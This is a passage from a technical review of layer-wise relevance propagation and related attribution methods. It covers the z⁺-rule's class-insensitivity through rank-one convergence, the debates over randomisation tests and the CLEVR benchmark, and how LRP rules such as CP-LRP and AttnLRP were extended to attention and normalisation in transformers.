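Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by covering either the object or its surroundings with average colours. Covering the object lowered the correct class's logit more than covering the surroundings did, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, though individual predictions may still depend on the background. The check is a perturbation test, so it has the weaknesses that localisation scores were supposed to avoid.

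Sixt and Landgraf call the evaluation of explanations "inherently circular", because judging a heatmap requires knowing how the network works, which is what the heatmap is supposed to show. Artificial data such as CLEVR reduce the problem, since researchers know which objects a question concerns, but a network can still answer correctly for the wrong reason.

Searching over rules makes the choice of metric matter more. Tuning a composite for localisation will move its heatmaps towards object outlines, whether or not the network relies on the objects. Testing on separate images, as Zimmermann and Loho did, guards against settings that suit only a few pictures, but it cannot correct a poorly chosen metric.

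Measurements are more convincing when tests with different weaknesses agree, as they do on ResNet-18, where the γ-rule beat SplitLRP on localisation, stability and two pixel-removal tests. The evidence for composites on VOC is narrower because Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured only localisation.

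## Whether the heatmap depends on the network's upper layers

A heatmap can outline the right object even if it doesn't depend on the network's last layers, which distinguish between the classes. Localisation scores rarely reveal this fault because most test photographs show a single kind of object. Sixt and colleagues used a photograph of a cat and a dog, and applied the z⁺-rule to VGG-16 to explain the outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The heatmaps were almost identical, with a difference of 0.000371 in L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values).

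Several researchers had noticed this failure, known as class-insensitivity, before 2020. One group blamed how these methods treat ReLU and pooling layers, but Sixt and colleagues traced it to the z⁺-rule's lack of negative shares. This is a serious problem for DTD, which prescribes that rule for every layer above the first.

### Why repeated z⁺ steps lead to one pattern

The fractions of relevance that one layer passes to the layer below form a matrix $Z$. Column $j$ contains the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to each neuron below.

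If $v$ is the relevance in the top hidden layer, the heatmap is $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n \, v$. Explaining a different class changes only $v$. Under the z⁺-rule, each $Z_i$ has nonnegative entries and, ignoring biases, columns that sum to one.

Suppose each layer has two neurons and the columns are always (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The upper half of the table shows where one unit of relevance ends up for each starting neuron. The lower half shows the same for the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which LRP-0 could produce.

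| Columns | Layers | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 | Difference per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Non-negative | 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| Non-negative | 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.34) | 0.01 |
| Signed | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 2 |
| Signed | 2 | (2.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) | 4 |
| Signed | 5 | (16.5, −15.5) | (−15.5, 16.5) | 32 |

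With the non-negative columns, at least 0.4 of the relevance goes to the first neuron below and at least 0.2 to the second, whichever neuron it comes from. So 60% of it is distributed the same way in either case, and only the remaining 40% depends on where it started. The difference after $n$ layers is therefore $0.4^n$, which is about 1% after five layers.

With the signed columns, the difference grows as $2^n$. We can still tell which neuron we started from, but small disturbances grow just as fast. Moving 0.01 of relevance from one top neuron to the other changes each score by 0.32 after five layers. This is how gradient×input can become noisy in a deep network.

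Negative shares do not always prevent convergence. With the columns (1.2, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), each layer multiplies the difference by 0.8, so it falls to about 1% of its initial size after 20 layers.

### The theorem and its exclusions

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version for layers that differ from one another. Let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be non-negative matrices of bounded size that approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, then

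$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c \, \gamma^\top$$

The right-hand side is a rank-one matrix, so all its columns are multiples of the vector $c$. Multiplying it by any $v$ gives $c$ times the number $\gamma^\top v$, so the pattern is always $c$ and $v$ affects only its scale. Under the z⁺-rule, that number is the explained logit because relevance is conserved. Most software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which removes even the information about the logit.

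The proof uses the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Adding a layer replaces each column with a non-negative mixture of the existing columns, which lies inside the cone they span. The widest angle therefore cannot grow, and its cosine cannot fall. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, it must converge. Sixt and colleagues then assume, for contradiction, that the limit is below 1. Unless the limit matrix has one of the excluded forms, the cosine would have to rise by at least a fixed factor infinitely often, which would take it past 1. The angle must therefore shrink to zero. In the example with non-negative columns, the angle is 42° after one layer, 17° after two and 1° after five.

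The exclusions matter for convolutional networks. Two columns are at right angles if their neurons share no inputs, and the relevance of those neurons then never mixes. A convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel keeps every image location separate, so convergence can happen only within each location. Larger kernels overlap and mix neighbouring locations, but more slowly than a dense layer, which mixes all its inputs at once.

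The theorem also concerns an infinite product of matrices, while real networks have a finite number of layers. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16. The chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially and reached a single direction, up to the computer's rounding error, after seven multiplications. Because these matrices were random, trained networks still had to be measured.

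### The measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images and three networks: a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), VGG-16, and ResNet-50, whose skip connections carry activations past some layers unchanged.

The random-logit test compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one by structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. One group of methods produced almost the same heatmap for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other group scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

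Sixt and colleagues also ran the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, who had reported that only guided backpropagation failed it. They randomised the network from the last layer downwards and compared heatmaps at every stage. The methods fell into the same two groups as before, and in one group the heatmaps stayed similar even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. For the z⁺-rule, randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap, as one would expect if the upper layers affect only a single number.

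For the most direct test, they introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random numbers, propagated them down through the network, then repeated this with different random numbers and computed the cosine between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the starting relevance had no effect on the pattern. They used five random vectors for each image, which gave 1,000 paths.

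| Method | Do different starting vectors end in one pattern? |
|---|---|
| z⁺-rule, also used in Excitation Backprop | Yes, among the fastest; median cosine above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | Yes |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = −4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50; noisy heatmaps |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly but still exponentially |
| Guided backpropagation and the related Deconvnet and RectGrad | Yes |
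| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

PatternAttribution's matrices contain the products $w_{ij} a_{ij}$, some of which are negative, so the theorem does not apply to it. Sixt and colleagues offer a partly empirical explanation. They measured how much more strongly each matrix stretches its top direction than the next one. This ratio was considerably larger for these products than for the weights alone, and in some layers the top directions of neighbouring matrices also lined up. They had only one set of fitted patterns to examine, but the result suggests that learning the root point from data does not make a heatmap depend on the upper layers.

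### Why DeepLIFT passes

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, compares the network's activations for the input with those for a reference input, such as a black or blurred image. It passes the differences backwards and keeps positive and negative contributions apart, but lets them influence each other at each linear layer. In simplified form, with $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the positive and negative signals from above, an input whose activation exceeds the reference receives

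$$r_i^+ = \sum_j \big( w_{ij}^+ \, r_j^+ + w_{ij}^- \, r_j^- \big)$$

The second product is positive because both factors are negative. If a neuron counts against "cat" and an input inhibits that neuron, the input gets credit for "cat". The z⁺-rule discards both negative factors, so it leaves out this contribution.

Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to see whether it explains the result. The positive and negative signals then went through separate chains of matrices, and DeepLIFT converged as fast as the z⁺-rule. This is good evidence that DeepLIFT passes because of how it handles negative relevance.

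Passing is only a minimum requirement, however. Gradient×input passes too, as would a method that returned new random noise each time.

### Whether randomisation tests mislead

That last possibility is one of the main objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, most of whose authors had worked on LRP or DTD. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two heatmaps, SSIM multiplies a comparison of their average values by a factor that depends on how they vary together:

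$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}[A, B] + C}{\text{var}[A] + \text{var}[B] + C}$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, this factor is then about 0.005. The paper proves that, among heatmaps with given patch means and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected score. A noisy method can therefore appear very sensitive to the network's weights simply because it is noisy.

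This is a strong reason not to rank methods by SSIM. But a score near 1 still means the method has not responded to the change, because noise would only make the two heatmaps less alike.

The paper's other objection is that a faithful heatmap should keep part of its shape when only the upper layers change. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so its score should be near zero before and after the change. In one experiment, the researchers randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and explained the output with a composite. The heatmap still showed the outline of a fish and still marked the surface of the lake as irrelevant.

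Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons have random weights with a mean of zero, and one group's activations are at least ten times the other's. If the strongly active group contributes positively to the neuron above, the probability that the other group contributes more is at most about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of this influence. When the researchers randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the heatmap barely changed. The logits before and after were still clearly correlated, so a completely different heatmap would have been wrong.

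These arguments justify some similarity between heatmaps, but not the cat-and-dog result. Both animals activate the lower layers, so neither should be marked irrelevant for lack of activation there. In that test, Sixt and colleagues changed only the class they were explaining and did not use a random network. Even according to the critique, the randomisation test is a valid yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the heatmap at all, and the z⁺-rule does badly on it.

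The researchers were also puzzled that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on randomisation tests but beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients in a test that replaced high-scoring patches with blurred copies. They averaged the results across 1,000 ImageNet images for each of three networks. Both results can be true because, in a photograph of one object, a heatmap that ignores the class will usually still find that object, and blurring the object will lower the network's output. Such a perturbation test therefore can't detect class-insensitivity, and neither can a localisation score.

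### An explanation by alignment

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose a different cause. They observe that the z⁺-rule, guided backpropagation and RectGrad all remove negative terms during the backward pass, and they argue that this makes the heatmap resemble the input. They measure this alignment by the cosine between the heatmap and the input.

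Eight neurons are enough to show the effect. Their weight vectors have length 1 and point 45° apart, and the input lies along the horizontal axis, halfway between two of them. The four active neurons then point 22.5° and 67.5° above and below the axis. Suppose the layer above sends a signal of +1 to the upper two and −1 to the lower two. The gradient is the signed sum, (0, 2.61), at a right angle to the input. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals and gives (1.31, 1.31), only 45° from the input. With many neurons and signals unrelated to their directions, the neurons with positive signals spread evenly around the input, and their sum points along it. Replacing the upper layers with random ones produces another set of unrelated signals, so the sum still points along the input.

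Zheng and colleagues prove this for a network with one large hidden layer whose random weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. For deeper networks, they show that better alignment in one layer improves it in the layer below, if the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles. Random weights in VGG-16 roughly met these conditions. The trained weights did not, and they produced less aligned heatmaps, though alignment still increased as more layers used the modified rules.

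Zheng and colleagues then tested their account against the others by removing most of the weights in the upper layers, which damaged the heatmaps far more than randomising the weights did. They take this as evidence against the rank-one account, which they think implies that no change in the upper layers matters. But they kept only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer and only one row and one column of each convolutional kernel. Removing so much stops much of the mixing between locations that convergence depends on, and can produce the zero columns and right angles that the theorem excludes, so the result does not refute the rank-one account.

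They also started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The two heatmaps differed when the pass started in a low layer, but hardly at all when it started in a high one. This counts against the view that large activations explain the insensitivity. However, rank-one convergence also predicts this result, because the starting relevance no longer matters after enough layers.

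They drop the z⁺-rule's division by each neuron's positive contributions, arguing that rescaling the heatmap removes any constant factor. But this factor differs from neuron to neuron, so rescaling doesn't remove it. For the network $f = [x_1 - x_2]^+ + 0.5\,[x_1 + x_2]^+$ at (3, 1), the z⁺-rule gives (3.5, 0.5), a ratio of 7 to 1, while their version gives (4.5, 0.5), a ratio of 9 to 1.

The two accounts are probably compatible, and under both the heatmap hardly depends on the class. Rank-one convergence explains why, and alignment describes what the heatmap looks like. Alignment also covers guided backpropagation, which falls outside the theorem because it is not a product of fixed matrices.

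### The dispute over CLEVR

The best evidence for the z⁺-rule comes from questions about computer-generated scenes. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built a benchmark of 10,000 images of these scenes with about 140,000 questions, and marked the pixels of the objects each question concerns. The plain background carries no information about the answer, and the test doesn't require altering the images or the network's weights. They measured what share of the relevance, and what share of the highest-scoring pixels, fell on the marked objects.

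Among the LRP variants, the z⁺-rule in all hidden layers with the zᴮ-rule at the input did best. On the strictest comparisons, it put at least 0.11 more of its relevance on the target than integrated gradients did. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers made no difference or slightly lowered the score, and using it in all the dense layers was consistently worse. This is surprising if the z⁺-rule loses essential information in dense layers, though the noise of LRP-ε with a very small ε may have outweighed the information it preserved.

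Arras and colleagues also question whether a heatmap needs to change with the class. They argue that an image classifier detects all the important features whatever class is being explained, and separates the classes only in its final linear layer. They consider class-discriminativeness "a slightly overstated goal" for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They are right that the classes share features, but the final layer weights those features differently for different classes. If a dog's ears raise the score for "dog" and lower the score for "cat", explanations of the two scores should differ at the ears.

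The 2022 journal version, as Sixt and Landgraf quote it, suggests that the convergence may become predominant only in networks with very many layers. The six-layer network's median cosine above 0.999999 is evidence against this.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network of the same design, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original. They computed z⁺ heatmaps for 1,000 cases and changed either the question or the answer to be explained, replacing the answer with a wrong one of the same type. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but in their examples, changing the answer did not visibly change the heatmap. Over all the cases, changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with the largest possible difference as changing the answer did.

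The network's design explains both results. It divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid of features, forms all 4,096 pairs of grid locations, attaches an encoding of the question to each pair, and passes the pairs through several dense layers. Changing the question therefore changes the activations in all of those layers, and the z⁺-rule builds its matrices from these activations. The answer affects only the starting relevance, which has little effect on the heatmap after several non-negative steps. So the z⁺-rule's heatmap can highlight the right object even though it hardly depends on the answer.

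Sixt and Landgraf call the question's influence on the heatmap an information leak. That seems too harsh, because the question is one of the network's inputs and a faithful heatmap should depend on it. Their test of the answers is also less conclusive than it looks. If the question asks for an object's shape, the evidence for "sphere" and the evidence for "cube" lie on the same object, so even a faithful method might highlight the same region for both. A faithful method should still be able to show that the object's outline counts against "sphere", which a z⁺ heatmap cannot do. They did not report how much gradient×input or DeepLIFT heatmaps change under the same test.

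### Whether composites cure the fault

Composites that use LRP-0 in the dense layers avoid the fastest part of the convergence. Sixt and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that the heatmaps from these composites changed. But convergence resumes in the convolutional layers, where the composites use the z⁺-rule. The upper layers therefore determine how much relevance each region of the image receives, but have little effect on the pattern within it.

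For example, suppose an image has a left and a right region with two pixels each, and the convolutional layers always divide a region's relevance between its two pixels in the ratio 2 to 1. LRP-0 in the dense layers gives the left and right regions relevances of 3 and −1.5 for "cat", and −1.5 and 3 for "dog".

| Method | Class | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Cat | (2, 1) | (−1, −0.5) |
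| Composite | Dog | (−1, −0.5) | (2, 1) |
| z⁺-rule throughout, fully converged | Either | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) |

The last row is scaled to a total of 1.5, like the others. The composite correctly places the cat on the left and the dog on the right. But suppose the two pixels on the left are the cat's ear and nose. The ear then gets twice as much relevance as the nose for every class, even if the network recognises cats by their noses.

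Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a final convolutional layer with 8 × 8 locations, where the upper layers can adjust only an 8 × 8 grid of weights. On the CLEVR network's 128 × 128 images, each location would correspond to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, though in practice neighbouring blocks overlap. This resolution is high enough to tell two animals apart. It is also consistent with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that composites have an advantage on photographs with several kinds of object.

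How well the remedy works depends on the architecture. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 kernels connect most locations. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole image in this network. They tested composites that use the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers, so their result does not directly apply to Montavon's version, which uses LRP-ε and the γ-rule. These two rules keep negative contributions, but each network has to be tested to see whether they keep enough of them.

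Another remedy is to subtract the heatmap for the competing classes from the heatmap for the chosen one. Contrastive LRP does this after scaling both to the same total. In the five-layer example at the start of this section, the subtraction leaves (0.01, −0.01). The signs are right, but the values are only about 1% of the relevance and shrink with every further layer. They still look like strong evidence once software stretches them to the full colour range.

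### An experiment that could settle the question

The tests so far are open to objection because they use random networks, altured images, or classes whose evidence may lie in the same place. One could avoid all three problems by training a network on images of two handwritten digits, with one set of outputs naming the left digit and another naming the right. The two sets would share every layer except the last, so for any image they would use the same hidden activations, but their correct heatmaps would lie on opposite sides. To confirm that each set relies only on its own digit, one could replace the other digit and check that the set's outputs do not change.

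One would then explain both outputs with each method and repeat the test with more shared dense layers. If convergence is the cause, the two z⁺ heatmaps should become more alike with each added layer, while the gradient×input and DeepLIFT heatmaps should remain different for the two outputs. If the z⁺ heatmaps also keep highlighting their own digits in the deeper networks, the fault matters less in trained networks than Sixt and colleagues believe.

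Composites need a harder version of the test, with two small symbols inside one cell of the final convolutional grid. A composite that only rescales a fixed pattern would divide the relevance between the symbols the same way for both outputs. If the division differed between outputs, the upper layers must be affecting the detail as well as the location.

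## Whether Taylor expansion settles the rules for attention and normalisation

The rules discussed so far apply to neurons that sum weighted inputs. Most language models are transformers, which also multiply activations by one another and divide them by quantities that depend on the input. The original derivation of DTD has no rule for these operations, so researchers had to extend it. Their extensions are a good test of whether Taylor expansion can select a rule or only justify one afterwards.

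A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention head lets one token collect information from others. It computes a query from the collecting token, and a key and a value from every token it can draw on. Multiplying the query by token $i$'s key gives a logit $q_i$. The softmax function turns these logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

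$$y = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_k e^{q_k}}$$

Layer normalisation standardises a list of activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

### How gradient×input breaks conservation

Gradient×input conserves relevance exactly in ReLU networks without biases, but not in a transformer. For example, an attention head might have a query of 1 and two tokens whose embeddings are the numbers 1 and 0, each serving as both key and value. The logits are then 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the head outputs 0.73.

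The first token raises the output through its value and also through its key, which increases the attention weight on that token. Gradient×input credits the first token with both effects in full, then credits the query with the second effect again. The scores are 0.93 for the first token, 0 for the second and 0.20 for the query, so they sum to 1.12 instead of 0.73. *XAI for Transformers* proves that the excess depends on the covariance between the logits and the token embeddings. Some covariance is likely in any trained head because the head computes the logits from those embeddings.

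Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. If we double all its inputs, the mean and standard deviation double too, and the outputs stay almost the same. Gradient×input scores therefore sum to almost zero. The exact fraction of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}$$

which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. For example, the inputs (3, 3, 1, 1) become (1, 1, −1, −1). Explaining the first output, which is 1, gives scores of (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0).

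The same paper compared the sum of the scores with the output in two trained transformers. In one, which classified handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated, meaning that a higher output tended to come with a lower total score.

### Treating the weights and the normaliser as constants

*XAI for Transformers* addresses this by holding the attention weights $p_i$ and the normalising factor constant during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation are then linear, so LRP-0 applies to both. The only code change needed is to exclude these quantities from differentiation before computing gradient×input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

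In the example head, the first token now receives a relevance of 0.73, and the second token and the query receive none. In the normalisation example, the relevances are (2.25, −0.75, −0.25, −0.25), which sum to the output of 1. Some relevance is still lost in a complete network, probably through the biases of its linear layers.

The paper calls these "ad-hoc propagation rules that are conservative by design" and supports them with perturbation tests rather than deriving them from a root point. One test starts from a blank text, restores the words in order of relevance and records the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for two collections of film reviews, where a larger area is better.

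| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Constant normaliser only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement comes from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone slightly improves heatmaps on SST-2 and slightly worsens them on IMDB, so repairing conservation in one operation does not reliably improve a heatmap.

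These scores may understate what LRP could achieve. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP rules in the attention blocks but not to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth activation function with a value of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08 at an input of 1. At that input, gradient×input passes back about 1.29 times the relevance it receives. The LRP rule passes back exactly what it receives, because relevance must be conserved and the function has only one input and one output.

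### AttnLRP's rule for softmax

Holding the attention weights constant means that queries and keys never receive relevance, even if they determine which token the model reads. *AttnLRP* sets out to include them by deriving rules from DTD. It expands each operation $f_j$ around a reference point $\tilde{x}$ and groups the terms as

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji} \, x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point. The term $\tilde{b}_j$ acts as a bias and contains everything else, including the approximation error. Input $i$ receives the share $J_{ji} x_i / f_j(x)$ of output $j$'s relevance.

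For softmax, the reference point is the actual input. Write $s_j$ for the $j$-th output. The slope is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ with respect to its own logit and $-s_j s_i$ with respect to any other. Dividing by $s_j$ leaves the messages

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = x_i \, (\delta_{ij} - s_i) \, R_j^{\text{out}}$$

with $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Adding up the messages gives the rule:

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}} \Big)$$

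This is gradient×input for a single operation, as acknowledged in a footnote. It also departs from the original form of DTD, in which a score is the slope times the distance from the reference point, $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$. AttnLRP takes the slope at the input but measures the distance from zero. If the input were the reference point for both, the distance would be zero and so would every score.

The choice of zero has consequences because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose that the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none:

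| Logits | Softmax output | Relevance of the logits |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.54, −0.27) |
| (0, −1) | (0.73, 0.27) | (0, 0.27) |

Adding a constant to both logits does not change the network's output, but it moves relevance from one logit to the other while the total stays at 0.27. The result therefore depends on an implicit root point, and Sixt and Landgraf criticised the same freedom to choose the root point in the original framework. Measuring each logit relative to the average of the two would remove the dependence on the constant and give each logit a relevance of 0.13. That choice compares the head with one that attends equally to both tokens, and the Taylor argument does not rule it out.

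The practical effect depends on where the constant comes from. A bias of 1 added to every key turns the logits (1, 0) into (2, 1) and changes the relevance of the keys. One layer further down, LRP-0 assigns exactly this difference to the bias, so the tokens' scores stay the same. If the constant comes from a feature that all the tokens share, it changes their scores too. The ambiguity therefore matters most to people who want to explain logits and keys. AttnLRP presents access to these internal quantities as one of its advantages.

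### Products and normalisation

The output of an attention head is a sum of products $p_i v_i$, so AttnLRP also needs a rule for multiplication. At the actual input, the first-order term of each factor in a product of $N$ factors equals the whole product. The terms sum to $N$ times the output, which leaves a bias of $-(N - 1)$ times the output. Spreading this bias evenly, or leaving it out and rescaling, gives each factor the same share:

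$$R_i = \frac{1}{N} \, R^{\text{out}}$$

Shapley values with a baseline of zero also split a product equally. For an attention head, the rule sends half of the relevance to the weights and half to the values.

An expansion around a root point gives a different answer. The product $p \cdot v$ is zero at $(p, 0)$, where its slope is $p$ with respect to $v$ and zero with respect to $p$. The expansion therefore assigns the whole product to $v$ with no error, which is the CP-LRP rule. The root $(0, v)$ assigns everything to $p$ instead, but softmax never outputs exactly zero. No single root point gives equal shares. Under DTD's original standard, a root must be a possible input, so CP-LRP is the better candidate for the Taylor rule for attention.

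For layer normalisation, *AttnLRP* recommends the rule from *XAI for Transformers* and aims to justify it with DTD. In an expansion at the actual input, the bias would absorb nearly all the relevance, which the paper calls "not meaningful". *AttnLRP* therefore expands the division step around zero, where each output depends only on its own input, and obtains a rule that passes relevance through unchanged.

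That expansion approximates the function very poorly. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, so a centred activation of 1 with a variance of 1 has an estimated output of 1,000 but an actual output of 1. The error does not affect the rule, because the paper either leaves out the bias or assigns it to the only available input. Any non-zero slope would have led to the same rule. Zero was chosen as the reference point because relevance had to be conserved.

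The example head shows the combined effect of the rules:

| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.93 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| CP-LRP | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| AttnLRP | 0.41 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

(The scores are rounded.) AttnLRP gives the query some credit, but more than a third of the output disappears into the softmax bias.

### Biases decide which rules work

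*AttnLRP* defends this loss by pointing out that softmax outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ inputs even when every logit is zero, so some of the output does not come from the logits. Because a product or a normalised activation is zero when its inputs are zero, the paper allows no bias there. This principle is sensible and explains why the method treats biases differently in different operations.

The bias in the softmax rule depends on the logits, so it is not $1/N$. For the first output it is 0.53 at logits (1, 0), close to one half, but 0.9995 at logits (10, 0). In a head that attends almost entirely to one token, nearly all the relevance sent to the attention weights is lost. According to the paper, a saturated softmax blocks relevance, and the method relies on the other half of the relevance reaching the tokens through the values.

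Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) had tried to conserve relevance with an earlier method, also based on DTD. They expanded softmax at the same point but spread the bias evenly over the logits. For logits (1, 0) and a relevance of 1 on the first output, this gives (0.63, 0.37). The second logit is zero but now has relevance to pass on. If contributions of 1 and −1 cancelled to produce that zero, LRP-ε with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ assigns them relevances of about 366,000 and −366,000.

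*AttnLRP* reports the same instability in the language model LLaMa 2-7b, which had answered a question about the height that climbers reached on Mount Everest in 1922. When the bias was spread over the logits, relevance scores reached $10^{15}$ in magnitude and the heatmap looked like random noise. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. The AttnLRP rule gave a plausible heatmap even though it uses the same expansion point as the unstable rule and differs only in how it treats the bias.

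*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* keeps the contribution of biases separate from that of the inputs. It explains driving systems that combine cameras with radar or laser scanners. Working forwards from the sensors, it splits each activation into one component per sensor and one for the biases. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from the camera, −1 from the radar and 2 from its bias, it passes on 3, −1 and 2 separately. The components always sum to the network's actual activation, so users can see how much of an output the biases account for.

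This solves the accounting problem but not the interaction between sensors. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the sensors, but the method stores that number and treats it as constant. A stronger camera signal can therefore shrink the radar's component without the method attributing any of that change to the camera. The paper's defence is that dividing every component by the same number preserves their relative importance.

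Transformers get the information they need about token order from a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier LRP methods ignored this encoding, so they violated conservation and missed the relevance of position and structure. Here too, the new rules were introduced to satisfy conservation.

### The evidence from language models

*AttnLRP* tested its rules on three language models, two of which answered questions about a text, and on the image classifier ViT-B-16. For the first four rows of the table, the researchers removed features in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. The last two rows give the share of correctly answered questions for which the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. Higher values are better in every row.

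| Test | Gradient×input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B-16, LRP-ε in linear layers | – | 2.53 | – |
| ViT-B-16, γ-rule in linear layers | – | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, answers | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, answers | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP outperforms CP-LRP in every comparison, and by a wide margin on LLaMa and Mixtral. The paper attributes the gap on Mixtral to the model's extra softmax and gating operations. On the image classifier, nearly all of the improvement comes from replacing LRP-ε with the γ-rule in ordinary linear layers. The new attention rules add only 0.13, and γ needs tuning for each model. For such image models, the paper recommends skipping softmax, as CP-LRP does, if speed is a priority.

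The researchers also used relevance to find neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic", and the relevance scores identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with a candy store. The experiment shows that the scores can locate neurons worth manipulating, but it does not compare AttnLRP's rules with any others, and amplifying a neuron for sweets would probably have a similar effect however it was found.

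### The comparison with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is occlusion for text. It scores each token by how far the output falls when that token is removed. This is slow for long texts because every token requires another run of the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* examines whether LRP, which needs a single backward pass, can approximate leave-one-out.

The paper's first objection is that splitting relevance equally at each multiplication makes the result depend on how the network groups the factors. The function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). Computing it as $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ gives relevances of (6, 6, 12), while computing it as $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ gives (12, 6, 6). Leave-one-out gives every input 24 under either grouping. AttnLRP's formula for three factors would give (8, 8, 8), so the problem comes from splitting the relevance in two steps.

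To test this in trained networks, the researchers built two classifiers for small images of digits, using attention without softmax. The classifiers had the same weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. AttnLRP's scores for one classifier had a correlation of 0.79 with its scores for the other, while for leave-one-out and for integrated gradients this correlation was exactly 1. But integrated gradients agreed poorly with leave-one-out, with a correlation of −0.37, so a method can be independent of the implementation without being a good approximation. AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out were about 0.07 and −0.07 for the two classifiers.

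The second experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned on two collections of film reviews. The table gives the correlation with leave-one-out and the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first. Higher is better for both.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
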